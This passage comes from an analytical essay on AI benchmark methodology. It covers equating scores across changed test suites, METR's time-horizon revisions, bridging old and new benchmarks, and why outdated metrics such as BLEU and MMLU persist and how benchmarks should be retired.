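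It is reasonable to assume that a leading model would solve all the removed questions, but not that a weak one would. A model that scores 36% on the hard subset would have a converted score of 63% on the full set. If it could solve only 80% of the removed questions, its real score would be 55%. The conversion also shrinks a 10-point gap on the subset to 5.7 points on the full set.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

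Benchmarks come and go so fast that evaluators may need to link dozens of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a method similar to item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The equation is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

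*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, which is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The table applies the equation to four of the paper's capability estimates. WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles about sentences, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The harder benchmark is hypothetical, with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3.

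| Model | Capability | Expected score on WinoGrande | Expected score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 90% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 84% |

GPT-5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4 on WinoGrande and 66 points higher on the harder benchmark, even though the difference in capability is the same. Someone who compared GPT-4's 83% on WinoGrande with GPT-5's 84% on the harder benchmark would think almost nothing had changed.

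The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, and measured everything else relative to it. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on it, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

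The original analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. The method works despite many gaps as long as enough models link the benchmarks. If one group of models had taken only the old benchmarks and another group only the new ones, nobody could tell from the scores which group was better, because adding 5 to one group's capabilities and its benchmarks' difficulties would fit the data just as well. To strengthen the links, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

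New benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. When few models do well on a benchmark, most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely affects the expected score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An evaluator who judges a successor in its first weeks is therefore relying on the least reliable part of the scale.

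The basic equation also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but guessing gives about 25% on four-option questions, and faulty tasks can put 100% out of reach. Many of the scores came from outside sources that tested different models with different scaffolds, so some of the differences in estimated capability may be due to set-up.

A larger problem is that one number cannot show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the equation predicted, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. GPT-6 Astra leads the latest index overall and has a record 170 on the mathematics version, but it scores 164 on the software version, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The overall index can still put an old coding test and a new mathematics test on one scale, but the software version is a better guide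 for a buyer who wants a coding model.

Equal steps on a common scale may not represent equal improvements in ability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI has no measure comparable to degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. If that is right, evaluators can use a common scale to order models and predict their scores, but a straight line on a chart does not prove that ability is growing steadily.

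### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR tries to avoid an arbitrary scale by measuring models in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, at which the model has an even chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the human times come from paying professionals to attempt the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeeded. For each model, METR then fits a curve:

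log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes. This chance is 50% when log₂ *t* equals *a*/*b*. If *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 13 minutes.

If a benchmark measures scores in hours of human work, evaluators can in principle replace its tasks without changing the unit. METR tried this in January 2026, replacing its first suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with TH1.1. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228. METR added 73, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The other 102 tasks stayed the same, to link the old scores to the new ones. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

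METR published horizons on both suites for seven models.

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on TH1 and 59 times as long on TH1.1, though neither model had changed.

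The estimated speed of progress changed too. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR suggests that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the improved suite worth a slight change in what is being measured.

The apparent acceleration could come entirely from the change of tasks. Linear equating on the logarithms of the seven pairs of horizons gives a slope of about 1.27, so one doubling on TH1 corresponds to about 1.27 doublings on TH1.1. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 130.

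METR notes that most of the new estimates fall within the margins of error of the old ones. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because those margins allow for a completely new set of tasks, while the two suites have many tasks in common. Even so, the new estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes, falls below the old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. To find out how much the switch affected scores, METR ran some models, including o3, on both sets of tasks in both systems.

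| o3's time horizon, minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 tasks | 94 | 78 |
| TH1.1 tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon on either software system. Changing the software made little difference on the new tasks, but on the old ones o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria. If METR had changed both the tasks and the software without this check, it could not have known that the longer horizon was mainly due to the tasks.

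### The old models that METR did not rerun

METR estimated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models with TH1 horizons. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others had been so far behind the best models of their time that they would hardly have affected the trend. Before o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 were withdrawn, METR ran them on the new tasks, but only with the old software.

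To show progress since 2019, METR joined the TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the TH1.1 estimates for later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, almost the same as before. Combining the estimates means assuming that the three early models would have had about the same horizons on the new suite.

The two GPT-4 versions suggest the opposite, since the horizons of both fell. If the conversion with a slope of 1.27 also applied to the three early models, the doubling time since 2019 would be about 154 days. But the conversion is based on horizons between 5 minutes and 5 hours, so applying it to much weaker models would be an extrapolation. The stitched trend takes its earliest points from the old suite, so the matching figure of 196 days is not evidence that changing the tasks was harmless.

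### Is a minute always a minute?

Joining two suites this way also requires the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same throughout. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. They used an item response model to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared those estimates with the time people took.

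Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

Within the flat stretch, a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. Both GPT-4 versions were in this stretch on both suites, which may explain why their horizons fell so much. Their position there is also a reason to distrust any conversion that depends heavily on them.

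When Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty follow this bent line instead of a straight one, their predictions for held-out tasks were better on all 12 of their measures. The estimates improved most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). METR's chart may therefore be better evidence of relative ability than of how many minutes or hours of work a model can do.

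The human completion times also contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Yet doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

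Changing the calculation can affect scores much as changing the tasks can. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Evaluators who publish a new series should therefore recalculate the old results with the same formula before comparing the two.

### A second suite for longer tasks

By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for TH1.1 to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, METR began to warn that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

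METR followed with a second suite, TH2, and new results on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

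A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. Whether the new figure looks like an acceleration or a slowdown depends on which period a reader compares it with, and on how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

A working week is also far beyond the 16 hours that TH1.1 could measure reliably, so the old suite cannot confirm the new estimate. Any link between the suites has to rely on weaker models and assume that difficulty keeps rising with human time on much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship to stay as straight as it has been.

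Some of the new results do not belong on the old scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A model can evidently handle a week of programming and still do badly at these tests. Equating the scores would combine both kinds of work into one number and hide this difference, so METR has good reason to report them separately.

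### Starting again or keeping one scale

An evaluator who changes a test can start a new scale or try to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. In October the firm changed the index, which now includes FrontierCode 2.0. September and October scores therefore come from different tests, and the difference between them does not measure progress.

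Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks progress on a continuous scale. That lets Artificial Analysis change the Intelligence Index whenever the tests become too easy for the leading models, without losing the longer record.

A reset is easy to understand. If the evaluator reruns the important older models, readers can compare them with newer ones without converting any scores. But models that nobody reruns drop out of the record. A reset also lets companies mislead readers, for example by setting a rival's old score beside their own new one.

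A continuous scale keeps older models in the comparison, but conversion errors build up each time the test changes. Suppose every conversion has a standard error of 2 points. After four conversions, the standard error is 4 points if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. If every conversion instead sets scores 2 points too high, the total error is 8 points. Frequent small updates can therefore distort a long trend more than one large update with a good bridge between the old and new tests.

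The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American pupils, has two assessments. It kept a long-term assessment whose results are directly comparable with those of the early 1970s, and built a main assessment with trends that start in 1990 for mathematics and 1992 for reading. The two trends do not quite match where they overlap, so estimates of how much pupils have improved depend partly on which test users choose. Having both tests at least lets users see the disagreement.

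### How long to run both tests

Evaluators should run both benchmarks until they have scores on each from enough models of varied ability. The number of models matters more than how long the overlap lasts, but evaluators have to finish before the older models become unavailable.

If the bridge models' scores follow a bell curve on both tests and the models are unrelated, the standard error of a converted score is approximately:

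Standard error = new standard deviation × √[(1 − *r*)(2 + (1 + *r*)*z*²) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of bridge models, *r* is the correlation between the two tests, and *z* is how many standard deviations the old score is from the bridge models' average. The table gives the 95% margins of error for a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 15 points on the new test.

| Bridge models | Margin for an average score | Margin one standard deviation away | Margin two standard deviations away |
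|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 points | 8.2 points | 12.9 points |
| 10 | 4.2 points | 5.8 points | 9.1 points |
| 20 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 40 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points | 4.6 points |

Five models scored on both benchmarks are too few for most purposes. Twenty give a usable conversion for typical models, but it isn't precise enough to settle a difference of two or three points. Models from the same family tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so twenty versions of three models would be much less useful than twenty unrelated models.

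The last column shows why the bridge needs weak models as well as strong ones. If evaluators bridge only this year's best models, old models will fall far below the bridge's average, where converted scores have the widest margins. The strongest models may also add little, because they all score near the old test's ceiling. The most useful bridge models score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests.

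To relate old scores to new ones, evaluators should therefore test existing models rather than wait for new releases, starting with those that developers plan to withdraw soonest. METR says that one evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, including six attempts at each task and a check for cheating. At that rate, fourteen models would take 14 to 28 weeks one after another, although a team could run several at once.

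If an evaluator wants 20 bridge models and can test 14 existing ones now, only 6 have to come from new releases. At two suitable releases a month, that would take three months. If no older models were available, collecting all 20 would take ten months, and none of them would be weak models.

The overlap should begin before the new test officially takes over, once its tasks and scoring have stopped changing. If the evaluator later repairs a large share of the tasks, it has to retest at least some of the bridge models. A sensible routine, based on NAEP's rule about new questions, is to include new tasks in one full round of testing before counting them towards the trend.

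Models that anyone can download make good permanent bridge models because no company can withdraw them. However, METR left GPT-2 out of TH1.1 because the tool software had changed, even though anyone can download the model. Evaluators should therefore also keep a working copy of the old software and every model's answer to every task. If the scoring rule changes, they can regrade the saved answers even when the model is no longer available, but this doesn't work if the tasks change.

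When too few older models remain to link the old and new scores reliably, it is best to show the break between them. METR did this on its TH1.1 charts by using different colours for estimates from the two suites and marking the three early models it had carried over.

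## How long old tests stay in use after better ones appear, and why

Old tests often stay in use for years after researchers show that another method is better. Three dates help measure this delay: when someone showed that the new method was better, when an influential body recommended it, and when most users dropped the old one. For the aortogram, those dates are roughly 1989, 1993 and 1996.

Dating when a better test appeared and when the old one fell out of use takes judgement, because one good study may not be enough to show that a method is better, and a few people will keep using almost any old test indefinitely. An old test can reasonably be counted as out of use when fewer than one in ten users rely on it as their main test. Use of the aortogram had already fallen below that level in the 1996–98 registry of aortic dissections.

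### BLEU, the longest case in AI

BLEU is an automatic score for machine translation that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation of the same text:

BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^¼

Here *p*₁ is the share of the translation's words that appear in the human version, *p*₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. *BP* is a penalty for translations that are too short, and equals 1 otherwise. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in the human version.

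Suppose the human translation is "The doctor examined the patient this morning".

| Machine translation | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This morning the doctor examined the patient | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 71 |
| The doctor examined the patient this evening | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 81 |

The correct translation scores 10 points lower than the one that gets the time of day wrong. Researchers pool the counts over hundreds of sentences, so many such errors cancel out, unless one system consistently rephrases more freely than another.

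#### When researchers showed something better

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which people judge the translations. A parallel contest tests how well automatic scores, called metrics, agree with those people. In 2015, chrF, a simple metric that compares sequences of characters instead of words, had an average correlation of 0.908 with human judgements, against 0.841 for BLEU. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) gives these averages and reports no year in which BLEU did better than chrF.

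Hardly any machine translation researchers stopped using the BLEU metric when newer ones appeared. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 machine translation papers published at the main language-processing conferences from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human judges. That share was higher in 2019 and 2020, at 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade, and 89% of those never appeared in another translation paper at these conferences.

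BLEU may have stayed in use partly because its correlations with human judgments looked respectable. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few outlying systems can make a metric look much better than it is.

Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft avoided this problem by measuring how often each metric ranked the better of two systems higher. They used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems. The raters saw the original text but no human translation, so they had no reason to favour a system whose wording happened to match one. COMET, a neural network trained on earlier human ratings, agreed with the raters on 83.4% of 3,344 pairs, and BLEU agreed on 74.6%. On the 1,717 pairs where the raters had a clear preference, COMET ranked the wrong system higher about 60 times and BLEU did so 203 times.

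COMET might have had an unfair advantage because it was trained on human ratings much like those used to test it. But it also did best on languages for which it had seen no such ratings. On parliamentary speeches, which differ from the news articles it was trained on, COMET judged 93.6% of 78 pairs correctly, compared with only 61.5% for BLEU.

#### When authorities said to stop

Kocmi and colleagues told researchers in July 2021 not to use BLEU, and recommended COMET as the main metric and chrF as a secondary one. In December 2022 the organisers of the WMT metrics contest repeated the advice against BLEU in a subtitle that began "Stop Using BLEU" (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*). This came seven years after chrF's good results in 2015 and two years after COMET's release.

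#### Where BLEU stands in 2025 and 2026

BLEU is no longer the standard metric in leading machine translation work. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined language-model graders with trained metrics and left out BLEU. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the newer metrics worked, the organisers instead used chrF++, a variant of chrF. In November 2026, Tencent's translation team compared its new models with rivals on general translation using two language-model graders and no BLEU (*Hy-MT3*, 2026).

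BLEU is still used elsewhere, including in a January 2026 thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*. The thesis says that BLEU agrees weakly with people on high-quality translations, but is useful for its historical record and for detecting poor translations and large improvements. Single documents like these can't show whether BLEU's share of users has fallen below one in ten.

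Meanwhile, COMET has lost its lead. The table shows how closely each metric agrees with human judges about which systems are better. The columns use different measures and texts, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| | Microsoft's tests, 2021 | WMT 2025, all systems | WMT 2025, systems unlikely to be tuned to metrics | WMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.885 (a variant, spBLEU) |
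| chrF | 75.6% | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| COMET | 83.4% | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.862 |
| Best language-model grader | – | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.924 |

The 2025 figures come from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). *Hy-MT3* reprints most of them for 2026. The later columns use COMET's 2022 model.

Developers had begun to train translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET, which raised the systems' scores more than their quality. When Lavie and colleagues excluded those systems, COMET matched BLEU but did not regain its earlier advantage. The 2025 texts were also longer and harder and covered more languages, which may explain the rest of COMET's lost advantage.

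Even so, the best language-model graders clearly beat BLEU in both years. BLEU also has a new problem. It treats human translations as correct, but machine translations are now sometimes better, and a system that improves on the human version loses points for it, as MRA would have if it had been scored against the aortogram. In 2025, judges ranked the human translations from English into Russian around tenth of 19 entries. BLEU's agreement with the judges was 0.15 lower for languages with weak human translations than for those with the best ones, while COMET's was 0.04 lower.

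*REBEAL* (2026) tested how such flaws affect rankings by damaging the human translations in seven ways. Five of these barely mattered, but swapping names in the translations reversed chrF's ranking of 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

### GLUE, ImageNet and MMLU

Wang, Singh and colleagues released GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding, in April 2018. Models passed its estimate of human performance within about a year, and in May 2019 much of the same team introduced SuperGLUE, which has harder tasks. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE in January 2021. Yet in June 2021 the LoRA paper still used GLUE to test its method for adapting a model to new tasks with fewer computing resources. This was reasonable, because an easy benchmark can show whether a method that uses fewer resources does as well as one that uses more.

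ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition after the neural network AlexNet won its 2012 contest. Many photographs show several objects but have only one label. In June 2020 Beyer and colleagues collected better labels for the test images and found that recent progress was substantially smaller than the original labels suggested. Researchers could have rescored their models' existing answers against the new labels with little effort. But in January 2022 researchers at Meta and Berkeley still promoted their new image model, ConvNeXt, by its 87.8% accuracy on the original labels.

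MMLU, released in September 2020, has four-option questions from 57 subjects. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions, and in 57% of the virology questions it examined. The audit came out in June 2024, the same month as MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. Hugging Face adopted MMLU-Pro that month for its popular ranking of open models, but OpenAI still reported an MMLU score of 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5%, so MMLU had little room left to measure improvement.

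| Old test | Better method shown | Change recommended | Use of the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortogram | 1989 | 1993 | First test for only 4.4% of registry patients, 1996–98 |
| BLEU | 2015 (chrF), 2020–21 (COMET) | July 2021 and December 2022 | Left out of WMT's ranking in 2025; in a thesis in January 2026 |
| GLUE | May 2019 | May 2019, in effect, by its own makers | Still in use in June 2021 |
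| ImageNet's original labels | June 2020 | No clear date | Still in use in January 2022 |
| MMLU | June 2024 | June 2024, by Hugging Face's switch | Still in use in April 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | No settled successor | February 2026, by OpenAI | Still in use in July 2026 |

Only the aortogram has a reliable date of disuse, because a registry recorded how much doctors used it. For the AI tests, the last column gives a date when some people were still using the test, so the true delays are longer. The table also leaves out tests that people quickly abandoned and forgot, and this omission would make persistence look more common than it is.

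It is still odd that BLEU outlasted the aortogram, an X-ray of the aorta. Hospitals needed new machines and trained staff to replace the aortogram, while chrF, a newer alternative to BLEU, runs on any computer in seconds.

### Why people keep using the old test

Researchers want to compare new results with old ones. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the papers that Marie and colleagues examined copied scores from earlier work instead of rerunning the earlier systems. Anyone who dropped BLEU would have lost those comparisons.

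Many comparisons of BLEU scores between papers were unreliable. Marie and colleagues scored one system's Japanese-to-English translations after preparing the text in several common ways, and the BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8. Papers often did not say which preparation they had used. Researchers commonly trusted differences of one or two points, so using an old score copied from another paper could hide a real advance or create a false one.

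Years of using BLEU also give people the illusion that they know what a two-point difference means. Lavie and colleagues calculated that BLEU scores must differ by 3.0 points for 80% confidence that human judges would find a significant difference. They published equivalent thresholds for dozens of newer metrics to make switching easier.

Having to rerun old models does little to delay the adoption of a new metric, because metrics can score saved translations. Kocmi and colleagues urged researchers to publish their translations for that reason. Rerunning models is a bigger obstacle to adopting a new benchmark, although San Joaquin and colleagues point out that today's models usually need no special training to attempt one, so switching takes less work than it once did. Switching to ImageNet's new labels took even less work, yet many researchers kept reporting results on the old ones.

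Reviewers can penalize researchers who drop an established metric before others do. Marie and colleagues quote a reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported another metric, METEOR, instead of BLEU. A young researcher who needs a publication has little reason to take that risk.

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little incentive to retire a benchmark that supports their claims of superiority, and that a change can invalidate what they have already told customers. The benchmark's makers may also resist retiring it, to protect their reputation and the software they have built around it.

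### Why everyone may wait for everyone else

A researcher who reports a new benchmark gains much less if nobody else reports it, because readers have nothing to compare the score with. Doctors who replaced the aortogram with CT didn't have this problem, since the change helped their next patient even if every other hospital kept the old test.

Suppose two laboratories are each choosing which benchmark to report. The old one is worth 3 points to a laboratory whatever the other does, because past results are available for comparison. The new one is more accurate and is worth 5 points to each if both use it, but nothing to a laboratory that uses it alone.

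| One laboratory's choice | Its payoff if the other keeps the old test | Its payoff if the other switches |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old test | 3 | 3 |
| Switch to the new test | 0 | 5 |
| Report both | 2.5 | 4.5 |

We leave aside the last row for now. If both laboratories switched together, each would get 5 points instead of 3. But if each expects the other to stay, neither will switch. If *q* is the probability that the other will switch, switching is worth 5*q* on average, which exceeds the 3 points from staying only when *q* is above 60%. The laboratories may therefore keep the old test even if both privately agree that it is worse.

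In this example, reporting both tests is worth 2.5 + 2*q* on average, after subtracting half a point for the extra work. That is better than reporting the old test alone once *q* passes 25%, and better than reporting the new one alone until *q* reaches about 83%. A period of double reporting can therefore start a change when few people would risk switching to the new test alone. It also produces the scores on both tests that evaluators need to convert old results.

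The numbers are invented, but they may help explain why a recommendation can matter even when it contains no new evidence. Translation researchers had seen chrF beat BLEU for years before 2022. WMT's organisers could give each researcher a reason to expect that others, including reviewers, would change metrics.

A recommendation has less effect when a developer prefers the old test because its own model leads on it. If that lead is worth 2 extra points to the developer, it gets 5 points by keeping the old test and can never get more by switching. Announcements about what others intend will not persuade it, because it isn't waiting for them to move. Customers or publishers would have to ask for the new score.

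### What delay protects and what it costs

The best argument for delay is that successors have faults that take time to find. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested COMET, the metric that WMT's organisers had preferred to BLEU. It gave empty translations scores of 0.34 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced Ukrainian translations with Russian ones, the score fell only from 0.832 to 0.807. One set of translations into Chinese scored 0.911 with an obsolete version of the software and 0.862 with the current one.

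COMET did not end the confusion over copied scores either. Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers and found that at least 12% did not say which COMET model they had used. They recommend running BLEU or chrF alongside COMET, because text-matching metrics immediately catch blank output and output in the wrong language. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-bench Pro after five months, which is a stronger warning against adopting a new benchmark too quickly.

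Old tests also let people track trends, but only if they keep running the tests the same way. The copied BLEU scores show that a series of results can easily look continuous even when the scores aren't comparable.

But a bad test misdirects research. Microsoft engineers used BLEU to decide which new models to show to human judges. Kocmi and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with the judges on 99.4% of the pairs of Microsoft models that had reached them. When they compared Microsoft's models with other companies' models, which BLEU had not preselected, its agreement fell to 90.7%. COMET agreed with the judges on about 98% of pairs in both groups.

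Developers had probably already used BLEU to reject the models on which it would have disagreed with people, and some of those models were probably improvements. Kocmi and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since nobody judged the rejected models and the surviving pairs might be easy for any metric. BLEU beat COMET on Microsoft's own models by only about two pairs in 161. But its fall of nearly 9 points in the other group is hard to explain if BLEU didn't affect which models survived.

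Delay in replacing an old test can also lead buyers to choose the worse system. Among pairs of systems for translating parliamentary debates, human judges had a clear preference in 78. BLEU would have picked the worse system in 30 of those pairs, and COMET in 5. A regulator who compares leading models by their MMLU scores has a different problem, because the benchmark is saturated.

The arguments for delay are mainly reasons not to rely on the new test alone, and they don't justify relying only on the old one, as 82.1% of translation papers did with BLEU in 2019 and 2020. Reporting both BLEU and COMET would have caught many of COMET's faults without leaving engineers and buyers dependent on BLEU.

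### Fixed periods and conditions

No single retention period fits all the cases, though a fixed one would be simple. If old tests kept their status for five years after someone showed a better one, the aortogram would have lost its status in 1994, which is about right. But MMLU would keep its status until 2029, although GPT-4.1 was already within about 3 points of the benchmark's likely ceiling in April 2025.

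A one-year rule would have retired the aortogram in 1990, three years before the blinded comparison that included MRI. The same rule would have been too slow for SWE-bench Verified, where scores reached 95–96% in July 2026, five months after OpenAI's warning. Counting model generations instead of years would adjust for the pace of progress, but it would not show whether the new test was any good.

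Conditions work better because they refer to the faults themselves. San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for retiring a benchmark, including saturation, contamination, a high error rate and tasks that no longer matter, but not age. They deliberately set no thresholds, and expect precedent to settle what counts as too many errors or too little room for improvement. In doing so they acknowledge how little anyone knows, but they also let a developer argue that its favourite benchmark has not yet reached the limit.

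A more definite rule would have worked fairly well for translation metrics. Under this rule, a metric would lose its status when a rival agreed better with human judges in two successive years of WMT's tests. chrF beat BLEU in 2015 (0.908 to 0.841) and again in 2016 (0.911 to 0.873), so BLEU would have lost its status at the end of 2016, six years before the organisers told people to stop using it.

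The same rule would by now have removed COMET's 2022 model, which chrF beat at ranking systems in both 2025 and 2026. A good rule is easy to devise in hindsight, and this one needs new human judgements every year, which most AI benchmarks lack. The result also depends on what the metric is used for, since COMET was slightly better than chrF at scoring individual passages in 2026.

An old benchmark should therefore lose its status one purpose at a time. Researchers can stop using BLEU to rank the best systems and still use it to detect blank output. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, WMT was right to keep an older kind of metric until someone had tested the newer ones.

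Announcing a date is still useful once the evidence meets the condition, because people can't tell from the condition alone when others will switch. In the example of the two laboratories, a date that raised each one's estimate of *q* from 40% to 70% would raise the value of switching from 2 points to 3.5, enough to beat staying. The interval before the date only needs to be long enough to run both tests on enough models, which may take about three months if most of those models already exist. If the successor turns out to be faulty in the meantime, the organisers can still drop the old test without promoting the new one.

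## Who retires a benchmark, and what to do with tests that guard safety decisions

An announced date helps only if people accept the authority of whoever sets it. Benchmark makers, ranking firms and contest organisers have each retired tests in their own way. In July 2025 San Joaquin and colleagues proposed a common procedure for all three groups. Government agencies could also use it when a benchmark's makers will not act.

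Who has the authority to retire a benchmark matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer may be deciding whether to keep a test that could delay its own product.

### A procedure for retirement

The proposal lists seven grounds for retiring a benchmark, and suggests how drastic the remedy should be for most of them.

| Ground | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models score near the ceiling on GSM8K | Depends on severity |
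| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked questions | Remove the leaked questions |
| Statistical bias | Most samples in a test for anomalies are normal, so a model scores well by calling everything normal | Rebalance the samples |
| Labelling errors | Wrong answers in the key, as in MMLU's virology questions | Correct a few; withdraw a badly affected part, or everything |
| Obsolete task | A reasoning benchmark asks models to unscramble words | Retire in full |
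| Outdated assumptions | A test hides one fact in a long text, but real systems have to find several | Retire in full |
| Shifts in meaning | Labels no longer match how people use the words | Depends on severity |

Partial retirement means repairing or withdrawing the faulty parts and keeping the rest under a new version number. Full retirement means nobody should use the benchmark to evaluate current or future models, though researchers may still study it.

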